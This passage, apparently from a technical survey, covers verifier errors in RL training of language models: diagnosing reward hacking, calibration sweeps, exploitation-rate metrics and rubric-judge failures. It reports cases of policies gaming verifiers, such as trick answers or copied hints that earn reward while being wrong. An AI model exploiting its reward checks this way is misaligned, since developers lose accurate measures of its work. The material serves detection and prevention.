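The audit found errors in the tests but did not show whether they would harm training. After 400 steps, a model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 percentage points behind one trained on the stricter tests, and the data were inconsistent with a gap much above 0.75 points. The share of false acceptances did not grow, so the policy probably kept making its usual mistakes without learning to exploit the tests. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy or a longer run could behave differently.

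Sampling also works badly on hard tasks. If only one of the 16 programs passes the original tests, the audit score depends on that single program. For each of the three models that Zhang tested, one task had a score of zero even though more than half of its rewards went to programs that failed the stricter tests. A developer can draw more samples for such tasks or use an attacker to look for exploits.

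### Deciding whether to train

No study has established a safe level of selection error. In Arunkumar and colleagues' original runs, verifiers with an error of 0.09 or less reduced true reward by at most 0.065, and those with an error of 0.19 or more reduced it by at least 0.158. The Stanford classifier failed even though its error was on the low side of that gap.

The scores for each kind of bad output are a better basis for deciding whether to train on the verifier. If the verifier scores a wrong output as high as a correct one, and the policy could easily reproduce the wrong output, the verifier needs repair before training starts. An exploit that scores lower than a correct output can still spread on tasks that the policy can't solve.

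The pilot also needs a limit, ideally chosen before seeing the results. Before training on the real access policies, Arunkumar and colleagues required an initial average reward below 0.8 and fewer than 60 of 150 steps without a signal under the exact reward. The run met neither requirement, so they did not treat its small damage figures as evidence that the verifiers were safe.

A verifier that passes its initial tests still needs checks during training, including repeated calibration. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of its training environments before launch, followed by 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One coding environment left reference solutions where the policy could read them, and another revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback.

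## Telling exploitation from other causes of a plateau

When task success stops rising, the policy may be exploiting the verifier. It may also have run out of tasks it can still learn from or reached the limit of its ability, or a strict checker may be rejecting its correct answers. The policy may even still be improving, but too slowly for a noisy evaluation to detect. To tell these possibilities apart, a developer needs several measurements from the same checkpoints, including at least one from outside the training loop.

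*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record alone can't show whether a verifier is being exploited. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer. In one world, all the answers it accepts are right, and in another, some are wrong. The verifier returns the same scores in both, so training produces the same record of outputs, rewards, probabilities and gradients. Any alarm computed from that record goes off equally often in both worlds. Even if we know that some accepted answers are exploits, the record can't show which ones. A person reading the log can still find hints, such as "Happy Birthday" given as the answer to an algebra problem, but recognizing that answer as wrong takes knowledge from outside the log.

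### What to log at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the developer samples several outputs for each task in a fixed held-out set, meaning tasks that the policy never trains on, and records:

- the proxy reward, on the training tasks and on the held-out outputs
- the success rate of the same held-out outputs under an independent check, such as exact answers, stricter tests or human review
- the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's current outputs
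- the share of training groups with equal rewards, split into all-accepted and all-rejected groups
- the average output length, and the share of outputs that hit the length limit
- pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, next to pass@1, the ordinary success rate.

The verifier and the independent check should score the same held-out outputs, so that memorisation of the training tasks can't explain a disagreement between them. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) instead compares reward on training tasks with performance on held-out ones. It rescales both curves and plots one against the other, so a healthy run follows the diagonal and a run with reward hacking bends below it. With a group size of four, two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters fell well below the diagonal. But a policy that memorises its training tasks would also fall below it, even with a perfect verifier.

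If an exact check takes little compute, researchers can run it on the training outputs themselves. Egashira and colleagues scored all 256 outputs from each training step with both the faulty checker and the exact one. They used each problem only once, so the results also measured success on new problems.

When checking every output is impractical, a reviewer can sample the accepted and rejected outputs separately. Suppose the verifier accepts 300 of 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer finds 40 wrong in a sample of 100 accepted outputs and 5 right in a sample of 100 rejected ones. At those rates, about 120 of the 300 accepted outputs are wrong and 180 are right, while 35 of the 700 rejected outputs are right. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, which is 120 out of 785, or 15%. It differs from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, 40%, which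 is also useful. The false negative rate is 35 out of 215 right outputs, or 16%. The success rate is 21.5%, compared with a mean verifier score of 30%.

Pass@k shows whether the policy can still find successes to learn from. Two policies can both have a pass@1 of 40%. The first solves four tasks in ten every time and never solves the others, so its pass@8 is also 40%, and all attempts within a GRPO group get the same reward. The second solves each task 40% of the time, so its pass@8 is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%, and nearly every group contains both successes and failures. The independent check has to score the attempts, because the verifier would count exploits as successes.

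A flat pass@1 can also hide problems that the policy can no longer solve. Gupta and Joshi describe self-grading runs in which, across three models, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. They also advise against treating entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible tokens, as a sign of a healthy run.

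### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Proxy reward | Independent success | Verifier errors | Groups with equal rewards | Output length | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Rises | Flat or falling | False positives increase | More all-accepted groups late in the run | Often shifts sharply | Flat or falling |
| Saturated reward | Flat, near its maximum | Flat | Steady | Mostly all accepted | Steady | Flat |
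| False negatives | Flat or slow to rise | Higher than the verifier's score | Many false negatives | Many all rejected | Steady, unless the policy changes format | Higher under the independent check than under the verifier |
| Capability limit | Flat | Flat, close to the verifier's score | Few of either kind | Many all rejected | Steady, or at the limit | Barely above pass@1 |
| Evaluation noise | May still rise slowly | Moves up and down | Steady | Many mixed groups remain | Steady | Moves up and down |

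These patterns follow from how GRPO works, and a plateau can have several causes at once. Exploitation often turns into saturation. When Egashira and colleagues used the checker that accepted near misses, its false positive rate approached 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every output earned the reward and training stalled. A log that started at step 100 would show a high, flat reward and many all-accepted groups, as it would if the tasks had become too easy, but with easy tasks, independently measured success would also be near 100%. A verifier too coarse to tell good outputs from bad can cause the same lack of training signal, but its false positive rate would have been high from the start.

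False negatives, where the verifier rejects correct answers, are easy to mistake for a capability limit because both leave groups with no accepted output on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. They also cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A developer who suspects a capability limit should therefore first read the rejected outputs on the hardest tasks. Fixing false rejections is likely to bring a modest gain. In one study they cite, it raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

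Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on failed runs on one or a few GPUs, gives similar first checks. If the solve rate is flat but the reward isn't zero, Verma checks whether the model can do the task and whether it earns reward too rarely. If reward rises while evaluation results fall, Verma audits each component of the reward and the policy's behaviour. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

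Once exploitation looks likely, saved checkpoints can show when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an auditing agent that picks out a suspicious pattern, measures how common it is at several checkpoints, and narrows the interval in which it spread. If a stock opening appears in 2% of outputs at step 100 and 70% at step 300, the next checkpoint to measure is step 200. The agent's three successful cases involved shortcuts in wording, structure or templates. An exploit that changes only the meaning of an answer would be harder to trace this way.

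### How much of a change is noise

For a success rate $p$ measured with one output on each of $N$ tasks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 40% success on 300 tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 300), or 2.8 percentage points, so a rise to 43% is barely more than one standard error. If the two checkpoints were tested on different tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, and a change needs to be nearly 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

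Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks helps, and how much it helps depends on how many results changed. If $b$ tasks went from failure to success and $c$ went the other way, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

A three-point rise in success rate on 300 tasks is a net gain of nine tasks. If the later checkpoint gains 27 tasks and loses 18, the standard error is 2.2 points and the rise could easily be chance. If it gains nine and loses none, the standard error is 1.0 point, and the rise is about three times that. The average success rates are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires logging the result for every task.

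Many of these switches happen only because the policy samples its answers at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers can detect an improvement in a model near 50% accuracy only if it is about 11 points or more. Pairing results by question and averaging several answers lowers that threshold to 2–4 points.

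In another of Wang's examples, two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison, and by 3.5 after Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging works well for comparing runs, but it blurs when success began to fall. A smooth curve can also make the results look more certain than they are, because every checkpoint answers the same questions and the curve doesn't show how different it would look with another set.

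Results also vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measures this variation by repeating the same recipe with different random seeds, which change the initial values of the trained parameters and the order of the data. Adding test questions doesn't reduce this variation, so when two verifiers are compared using one training run each, their results may differ by chance alone. Very small tests can also rank the candidates wrongly. In one of Verma's evaluations, the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

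With a standard error of 2.8 points, noise can also make a real gain of a few points look like a plateau. To show that success is flat, a developer has to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a change of that size.

### Measuring exploitation of a rubric judge

Mahmoud and colleagues made the most complete set of these measurements for rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the other training settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored outputs for evaluation but not for the reward. The weak judge was even less reliable in science than in medicine. In science, it agreed with the panel on 75.8% of criteria, compared with 92.1% for the strong judge.

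Every 25 steps, both the training judge and the panel scored the policy's answers to 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of that new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,n_c\,u_c}{\sum_c w_c\,n_c}$$

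Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, $n_c$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $u_c$ is 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously. Take an answer with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Credit before | Credit now | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | Yes | All three reject |
| B | 3 | No | Yes | All three accept |
| C | 2 | No | Yes | Two reject, one accepts |
| D | 4 | Yes | Yes | All three reject |

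The new credit totals 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, and only A counts as wrong, so the rate is 50%. C doesn't count as wrong because the panel is split, which makes the measure conservative, and D is left out because its credit is old.

Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, as mentioned earlier, and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge in medicine, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel scored these policies higher than the 7-billion-parameter policy, so a more capable policy can do better work and still exploit the judge.

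When real improvement slows, wrong credits make up a larger share of new credits even if the policy finds them no faster than before, so the total number of wrong credits matters as well as the rate. In these runs, the totals support the same conclusion as the rate, since the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one.

The HealthBench results mentioned earlier came from 1,000 questions graded by GPT-4.1. The starting model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The final difference between the two policies is 3.9 points, and the weak run's fall from its peak is 1.5 points. Because there was only one run per judge, the difference between the policies is a more secure finding than the weak run's decline.

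To see how the judges went wrong, they had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each of 53,447 wrong credits and grouped the descriptions into three types:

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0%): the criterion has several parts, and the judge gives credit when the answer meets only some of them. An answer might explain two examples when the rubric requires three.
- *Implicit content treated as explicit* (34.6%): the judge credits something that the answer never states, such as the reason for a recommendation.
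- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%): the judge accepts a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, instead of the specific claim.

The mix of error types hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. Training the policy therefore produced more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds. This makes the three types useful for testing a rubric judge before training, although a language model both described and sorted the errors.

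### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three large judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge. The *self-internalisation gap* compares how the policy behaves with and without sight of the rubric:

1. Put the rubric for each of 300 questions in the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten answers.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to each answer with the rubric in view.
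3. Remove the rubric and compute the same quantity for the same answer.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the answers.

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers more likely. If the average log-probability is −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −1.0 − (−0.6) = −0.4. If later training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −0.8, the gap narrows to −0.2, because the policy has become more likely to write these answers without the rubric. When the gap stops narrowing, that likelihood has stopped rising.

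Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judges, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it could not have been used to decide when to stop early. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while choosing by training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. Both losses are small, so early stopping in these runs would have saved computing time but improved quality only slightly. The 7-billion-parameter medical run, for example, peaked at step 250 of 475.

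The method works only if the policy can write good answers when it sees the rubric. In medicine, the panel scored those answers 0.75 to 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. The untrained model already scored 0.75 with the rubric in view, so it could meet most of the criteria once it knew what they were. The proof in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* doesn't apply to the gap because the rubric and the policy's ability to follow it supply information about good answers that the rewards don't contain.

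Longer answers don't explain the signal. Answers grew more under the weak medical judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than under the strong one (to 2.8 times), yet the gap stalled under the weak judge. However, the evidence comes from a single model family, and a developer can recognise a peak only after several worse checkpoints.

### When the rubric is at fault

Using a stronger judge does not correct flaws in the rubric. After the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and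 2.91 lower on conciseness.

Criteria that rewarded answers for including things carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a rebalanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Part of the preference for the original model may also come from the instructions for judging without a rubric, which told the judging models to mark down a long answer with several errors relative to a short, accurate one.

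On HealthBench questions, the policy's rubric score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 while its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The HealthBench score alone could not have revealed this decline, because it uses rubrics, as the training reward does. An independent check should therefore measure something different from the training reward, as well as use a different judge. A stronger judge still helped, since overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one.

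The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with the verdicts of medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that a judge can't score well by favouring the more common verdict. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong training judge 80.1 to 80.2, and the weak judge 74.5 to 76.3. The strong judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and the 15–28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may include the panel's mistakes as well as its own. The comparison between the weak and strong judges is more reliable than either exploitation rate alone.

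### A gap without exploitation

Zhang's study of weak unit tests shows why a gap between reward and success doesn't prove exploitation. Zhang trained two copies of the same model, with five seeds each, rewarding one for passing the few original tests and the other for passing a larger, stricter set. The first copy earned 8.37 points more training reward, but the two scored almost the same on held-out tasks.

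The trend also differed from the one under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge. Wrong acceptances made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. Zhang then sampled programs from three untrained models and kept those that passed only the original tests. For 9 of the 11 persistent error patterns examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. In the largest pattern, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on one exploit.

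There was still pressure towards wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was counted as a wrong acceptance, and these programs received all the positive advantage. Some of them were correct, because the larger tests are also sometimes wrong. As Zhang allowed for more of these errors, the share of wrong acceptances that were actually bad code fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. Errors in the independent check can therefore create part of the gap.

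Before seeing any results, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest difference that would count as harmless. The upper bound on the held-out gap was 0.75 points, half that limit. But both copies improved by less than 3 points on held-out tasks of the same kind, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be more than a quarter of either copy's gain. The 800-step follow-up used two other small models. For one of them, the test would have missed a four-point rise in the share of wrong acceptances about 63% of the time.

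In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose a reason why some leaks are harmless and others harmful. A wrong program that passes one task's tests usually earns nothing on other tasks, whereas a trick such as "python" earned reward on every problem. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of wrong acceptances fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

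Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned reward were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when a different wrong answer earned reward on each problem. When the same wrong answer earned reward on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between seeds, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. An update on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, so if a wrong answer earns no reward on some problems, it becomes less likely on all of them. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

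This is a hypothesis about larger models, and it doesn't fit Zhang's results perfectly, since the share of wrong acceptances held steady instead of falling. It does suggest checking, when a gap appears, whether the same error earns reward on many tasks, because a repeated error is more worrying than the same number of unrelated ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the shared wrong answer left accuracy 8 points higher than removing an equal number of scattered wrong answers, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate.

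### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that few studies describe their verifiers well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They propose a reporting protocol:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its identity, version and answer-extraction settings; whether it judges steps or whole outputs; the evaluation grader, separately |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or $J$ and its margin of error, measured on what the policy itself writes when training begins and again when it finishes; tests with hostile text for model judges |
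| Training | Independent success beside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; pass@k with pass@1; the variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results for each problem and category |
| Self-grading | How often the rewards were right, as well as how often the majority answers were |
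| Data | Checks of the reference answers; removal of exploits from example solutions; the verifier's verdicts and the code |

The comparison with random rewards guards against crediting the verifier for gains it didn't cause. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some suspect that the Qwen model's training data already included the benchmark.

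Self-grading has a separate line because the majority answers and the rewards can differ widely in accuracy. At the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly received no reward.

The protocol requires error rates only at the start and end of training. A developer deciding when to stop also needs them at the checkpoints in between, because a policy can peak mid-run, as Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy did.

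## Checking calibration across thresholds and checkpoints

A verifier is *calibrated* if its scores match success rates, so that 70% of the outputs scoring 0.7 succeed. Training changes the outputs, so a verifier that is well calibrated at the first checkpoint can be badly calibrated by the last. A *calibration sweep* tracks this by measuring how often outputs with a given score succeed, at many score thresholds and checkpoints.

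### Measures of calibration

To draw a *reliability curve*, a developer sorts labelled outputs into bins by score and plots each bin's success rate against its mean score. A calibrated verifier's curve follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs:

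$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{mean score}_b\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each output's score $s_i$ and its result $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

At the start of the hundred-task example, 20 successes score 0.9 and 80 ordinary failures score 0.2. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the Brier score is 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.034, where lower is better for both.

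A low ECE doesn't make a verifier useful. If 40% of outputs succeed, a verifier that gives every output 0.4 has an ECE of zero, yet GRPO learns nothing from it because all the rewards are equal. Its Brier score of 0.24 reveals the problem. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but compares verifiers by the Brier score and a similar measure, log-loss.

ECE also depends on the bins and hides the direction of the error. After the exploit spreads in the example, 40 successes score 0.9 and 60 exploits score 0.85. Bins of width 0.1 give an ECE of 0.55, but one bin from 0.8 to 1 gives 0.47, because the verifier's underrating of successes offsets some of its overrating of exploits. *No Free Checker* recommends reporting the score minus the success rate for each bin, which shows the direction of the error.

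### Running the sweep

1. Take the current policy's outputs on the held-out tasks, with their verifier scores and trusted labels, from the checkpoint's log.
2. Sort the outputs into bins by score and compute the success rate in each bin.
3. For each threshold, compute the *acceptance rate*, which is the share of outputs scoring at least that much, and the *precision*, which is the share of those accepted outputs that succeed.
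4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 separately for easy, medium and hard tasks.
5. Do the same at later checkpoints, with the same bins, thresholds and labelling method.

For the hundred tasks, the sweep gives these results:

| Stage | ECE | Brier score | Accepted at 0.8 | Precision at 0.8 | Precision at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.18 | 0.034 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| After real learning | 0.16 | 0.028 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
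| After the exploit spreads | 0.55 | 0.438 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| If the exploit scores 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Precision at a threshold of 0.8 falls from 100% to 40%, although the verifier did not change. Raising the threshold to 0.88 removes the exploit that scores 0.85 and keeps every success, because the successes score 0.9. No threshold can remove an exploit that scores 0.95 without also rejecting the successes. With 40 successes and 60 such exploits, raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.92 would reject all the successes and keep all the exploits, so precision would drop from 40% to zero.

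A threshold that works in a sweep may also fail later. Real exploits vary in score, and if a few versions score above 0.88, they will earn the full reward and become more common. A developer who raises the threshold during a run therefore needs to repeat the sweep at the next checkpoint.

Verifiers that return only 1 or 0 have no threshold to adjust, but their precision can still fall. In the language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the model had to rewrite a string of digits by given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The starting model had learned from equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

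Separate curves for easy and hard tasks matter because errors can cancel when the tasks are pooled. Suppose that outputs scoring 0.5 succeed 80% of the time on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the pooled success rate is 50% and the verifier looks perfectly calibrated at that score, although it is off by 30 percentage points on both.

### How many labels a bin needs

When the success rate is near 50%, a bin needs about 96 labels for a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 384 for a margin of 5. Near 90%, 35 labels are enough for a margin of 10. If all 30 labels in a bin are successes, the true success rate could still be as low as about 90%. Outputs for the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 labels from 100 tasks give a more precise estimate than 100 labels from ten tasks.

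Labelling 100 outputs in each of ten bins would take 1,000 labels at every checkpoint, and doing this separately for three levels of difficulty would take 3,000. The developer can save effort by labelling mostly high-scoring outputs, since those earn the reward. If some bins get more labels than others, any overall figure must weight each bin by its share of all outputs.

Too few labels also inflate the measured ECE. If a verifier is perfectly calibrated and half the outputs in a bin succeed, chance alone puts the measured success rate an average of 12 points away from 50% with ten labels, and 4 points away with 100. These chance errors don't cancel, because ECE adds up absolute distances. A rise in ECE from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore means little if the second checkpoint had fewer labels.

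Some tasks lack labels suited to a reliability curve. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes improving a judge by repeatedly comparing its scores with experts' scores, studying the mismatches and rewriting the judge's instructions. Of the study's ten sets of tasks, mostly reviews of legal and commercial documents, only one produced numerical scores that could be compared with human ones. Before plotting a curve for tasks without suitable labels, the developer has to define what counts as success and have people label outputs by that definition.

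### Stronger policies make errors that are harder to detect

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers. The drop from 68% to 17% that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this study. It is a drop in the *true negative rate*, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker solver, Llama-3.1-8B, but 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The study compared different models rather than checkpoints of one model.

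Zhou and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's failures didn't come from a separate set of harder problems. They attribute the drop to a difference in the kind of mistake. Weak models contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. According to a separate model judge, visible errors became rarer as solvers got stronger.

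Precision alone can hide this loss. The table below combines the measured true negative rates with invented success rates and the assumption that the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers.

| Policy and tasks | Success rate | Wrong answers rejected | Precision | Youden's index $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy, all tasks | 40% | 68% | 66% | 0.63 |
| Strong policy, all tasks | 80% | 17% | 82% | 0.12 |
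| Strong policy, hard tasks | 20% | 17% | 22% | 0.12 |

Precision rises from 66% to 82% because the strong policy makes fewer mistakes, even though the verifier now misses most of them. On the tasks where the strong policy still has much to learn, more than three-quarters of the accepted answers are wrong. A sweep should therefore include precision and both error rates at each threshold.

Verifiers made more false rejections on harder problems, but their true negative rates showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own answers were more often wrong on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections they examined on hard problems.

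A larger verifier may not help much. When the solver was strong, filtering its answers with GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than filtering them with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why optimisation invalidates a calibration

The survey *No Free Checker* argues that, in robotics, a verifier's original calibration no longer holds once a policy trains against it. The survey discusses *conformal prediction*, which adds a margin of error to each score. The developer measures the verifier's errors on attempts with known results and picks a margin wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those errors. The margin will cover the same share of errors on later attempts only if they come from the same pool as the original ones.

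In the hundred-task example, every score at the start is within 0.2 of the true result, so a margin of 0.2 covers all 100 outputs. After the exploit spreads, the same margin covers only the 40 successes. Keeping only high-scoring attempts can by itself lower coverage, because it favours attempts that the verifier overrates. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but they guarantee the stated coverage only in the long run, and training may end before then.

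If a process score estimates the chance of eventual success, its calibration can change even when the policy writes exactly the same steps, because that chance depends on the policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the process score, $q_1$ the chance of success under the policy whose attempts trained the PRM, and $q_2$ the chance under the current policy:

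$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Suppose the PRM scores a step at 0.45, and the old policy succeeded from that step 40% of the time, while the improved policy succeeds 70% of the time. The score was 0.05 too high for the old policy, but it is 0.25 too low for the improved one because the success rate has risen by 0.30. Labels from the old policy would miss the error caused by this change, so the developer must have the current policy finish the partial attempts when labeling process scores in a sweep.

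### Why recalibration often leaves the exploit in place

The usual response to poor calibration is to fit a curve that converts each score into the observed success rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *temperature scaling*, which divides the judge's raw output by a constant before turning it into a probability. *Platt scaling* multiplies the raw output by one constant and adds another. Both normally give a strictly increasing curve. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of PRMs that overestimate the chance of success, points out that such a curve changes calibration without changing the order of the scores.

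GRPO can undo even a large correction. Take four failed attempts at a task, one of which is an exploit:

| | Exploit | Each ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Original advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Recalibrated score | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| New advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The new scores are almost perfectly calibrated, since none of these outputs succeeds. But dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the gap between the scores, so the update is the same as before.

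Recalibration helps when the group contains a success. With one success, one exploit and six ordinary failures, the original advantages were about +1.8, +1.6 and −0.6. If the success keeps its score of 0.9 while the exploit drops to 0.02 and the ordinary failures to 0.01, the advantages become +2.65, −0.35 and −0.38. Training now discourages the exploit almost as much as an ordinary failure. The problem remains on tasks that the policy never solves, which is where the exploit spreads in the example. If the exploit originally scores 0.95, a strictly increasing recalibration curve can't help even on solvable tasks, because the exploit will always rank above the success.

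Without the division, recalibration would cut the exploit's advantage in the group of four from 0.49 to 0.0075, only slightly above that of ordinary failures.

Gupta and Joshi describe a related problem with methods that correct rewards for known error rates, which is that group normalisation cancels the correction unless the correction comes afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with another kind of reward correction. Sixteen models were trained to write fast programs, with a reward that compared each program with adjusted human running times. Results were nearly the same for all eight versions of the adjustment formula used in training, but using a different formula in the final evaluation changed the scores substantially. The formula calibrates running times rather than probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence about verifier scores.

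To change which outputs training favours, the developer has to create ties, leave some outputs out or add information:

- **Ties.** A threshold of 0.88 gives exploits at 0.85 the same reward as ordinary failures, so training no longer prefers them. *Isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that may have flat stretches, would do the same if the labelled data included the exploit. If the exploit scored 0.95, isotonic regression would give it and the successes the same value, so it would still earn more than an ordinary failure.
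- **Abstention.** The trainer can exclude outputs in a score range where precision has collapsed. This stops the update from rewarding the exploit but doesn't discourage it, and it also discards any successes in that range. Abstention based on a calibration sweep appears to be untested inside training.
- **New information.** An answer key, a further test or a feature such as the presence of a known trick phrase can separate outputs that have the same score. A recalibration that uses such a feature can change the order, because it no longer depends on the score alone.

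In the digit-rewriting experiment, new information was effective when used during training. When the trainer checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of answers to test prompts were correct.

### Two verifiers for software agents

Gadetsky and colleagues' two PRMs were equally good for selection but not for training. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, found the same with verifiers for agents that fix bugs in open-source software. These verifiers read the agent's whole record of work and its proposed fix, without running the code, and return the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the fix resolves the problem.

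| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing the best attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

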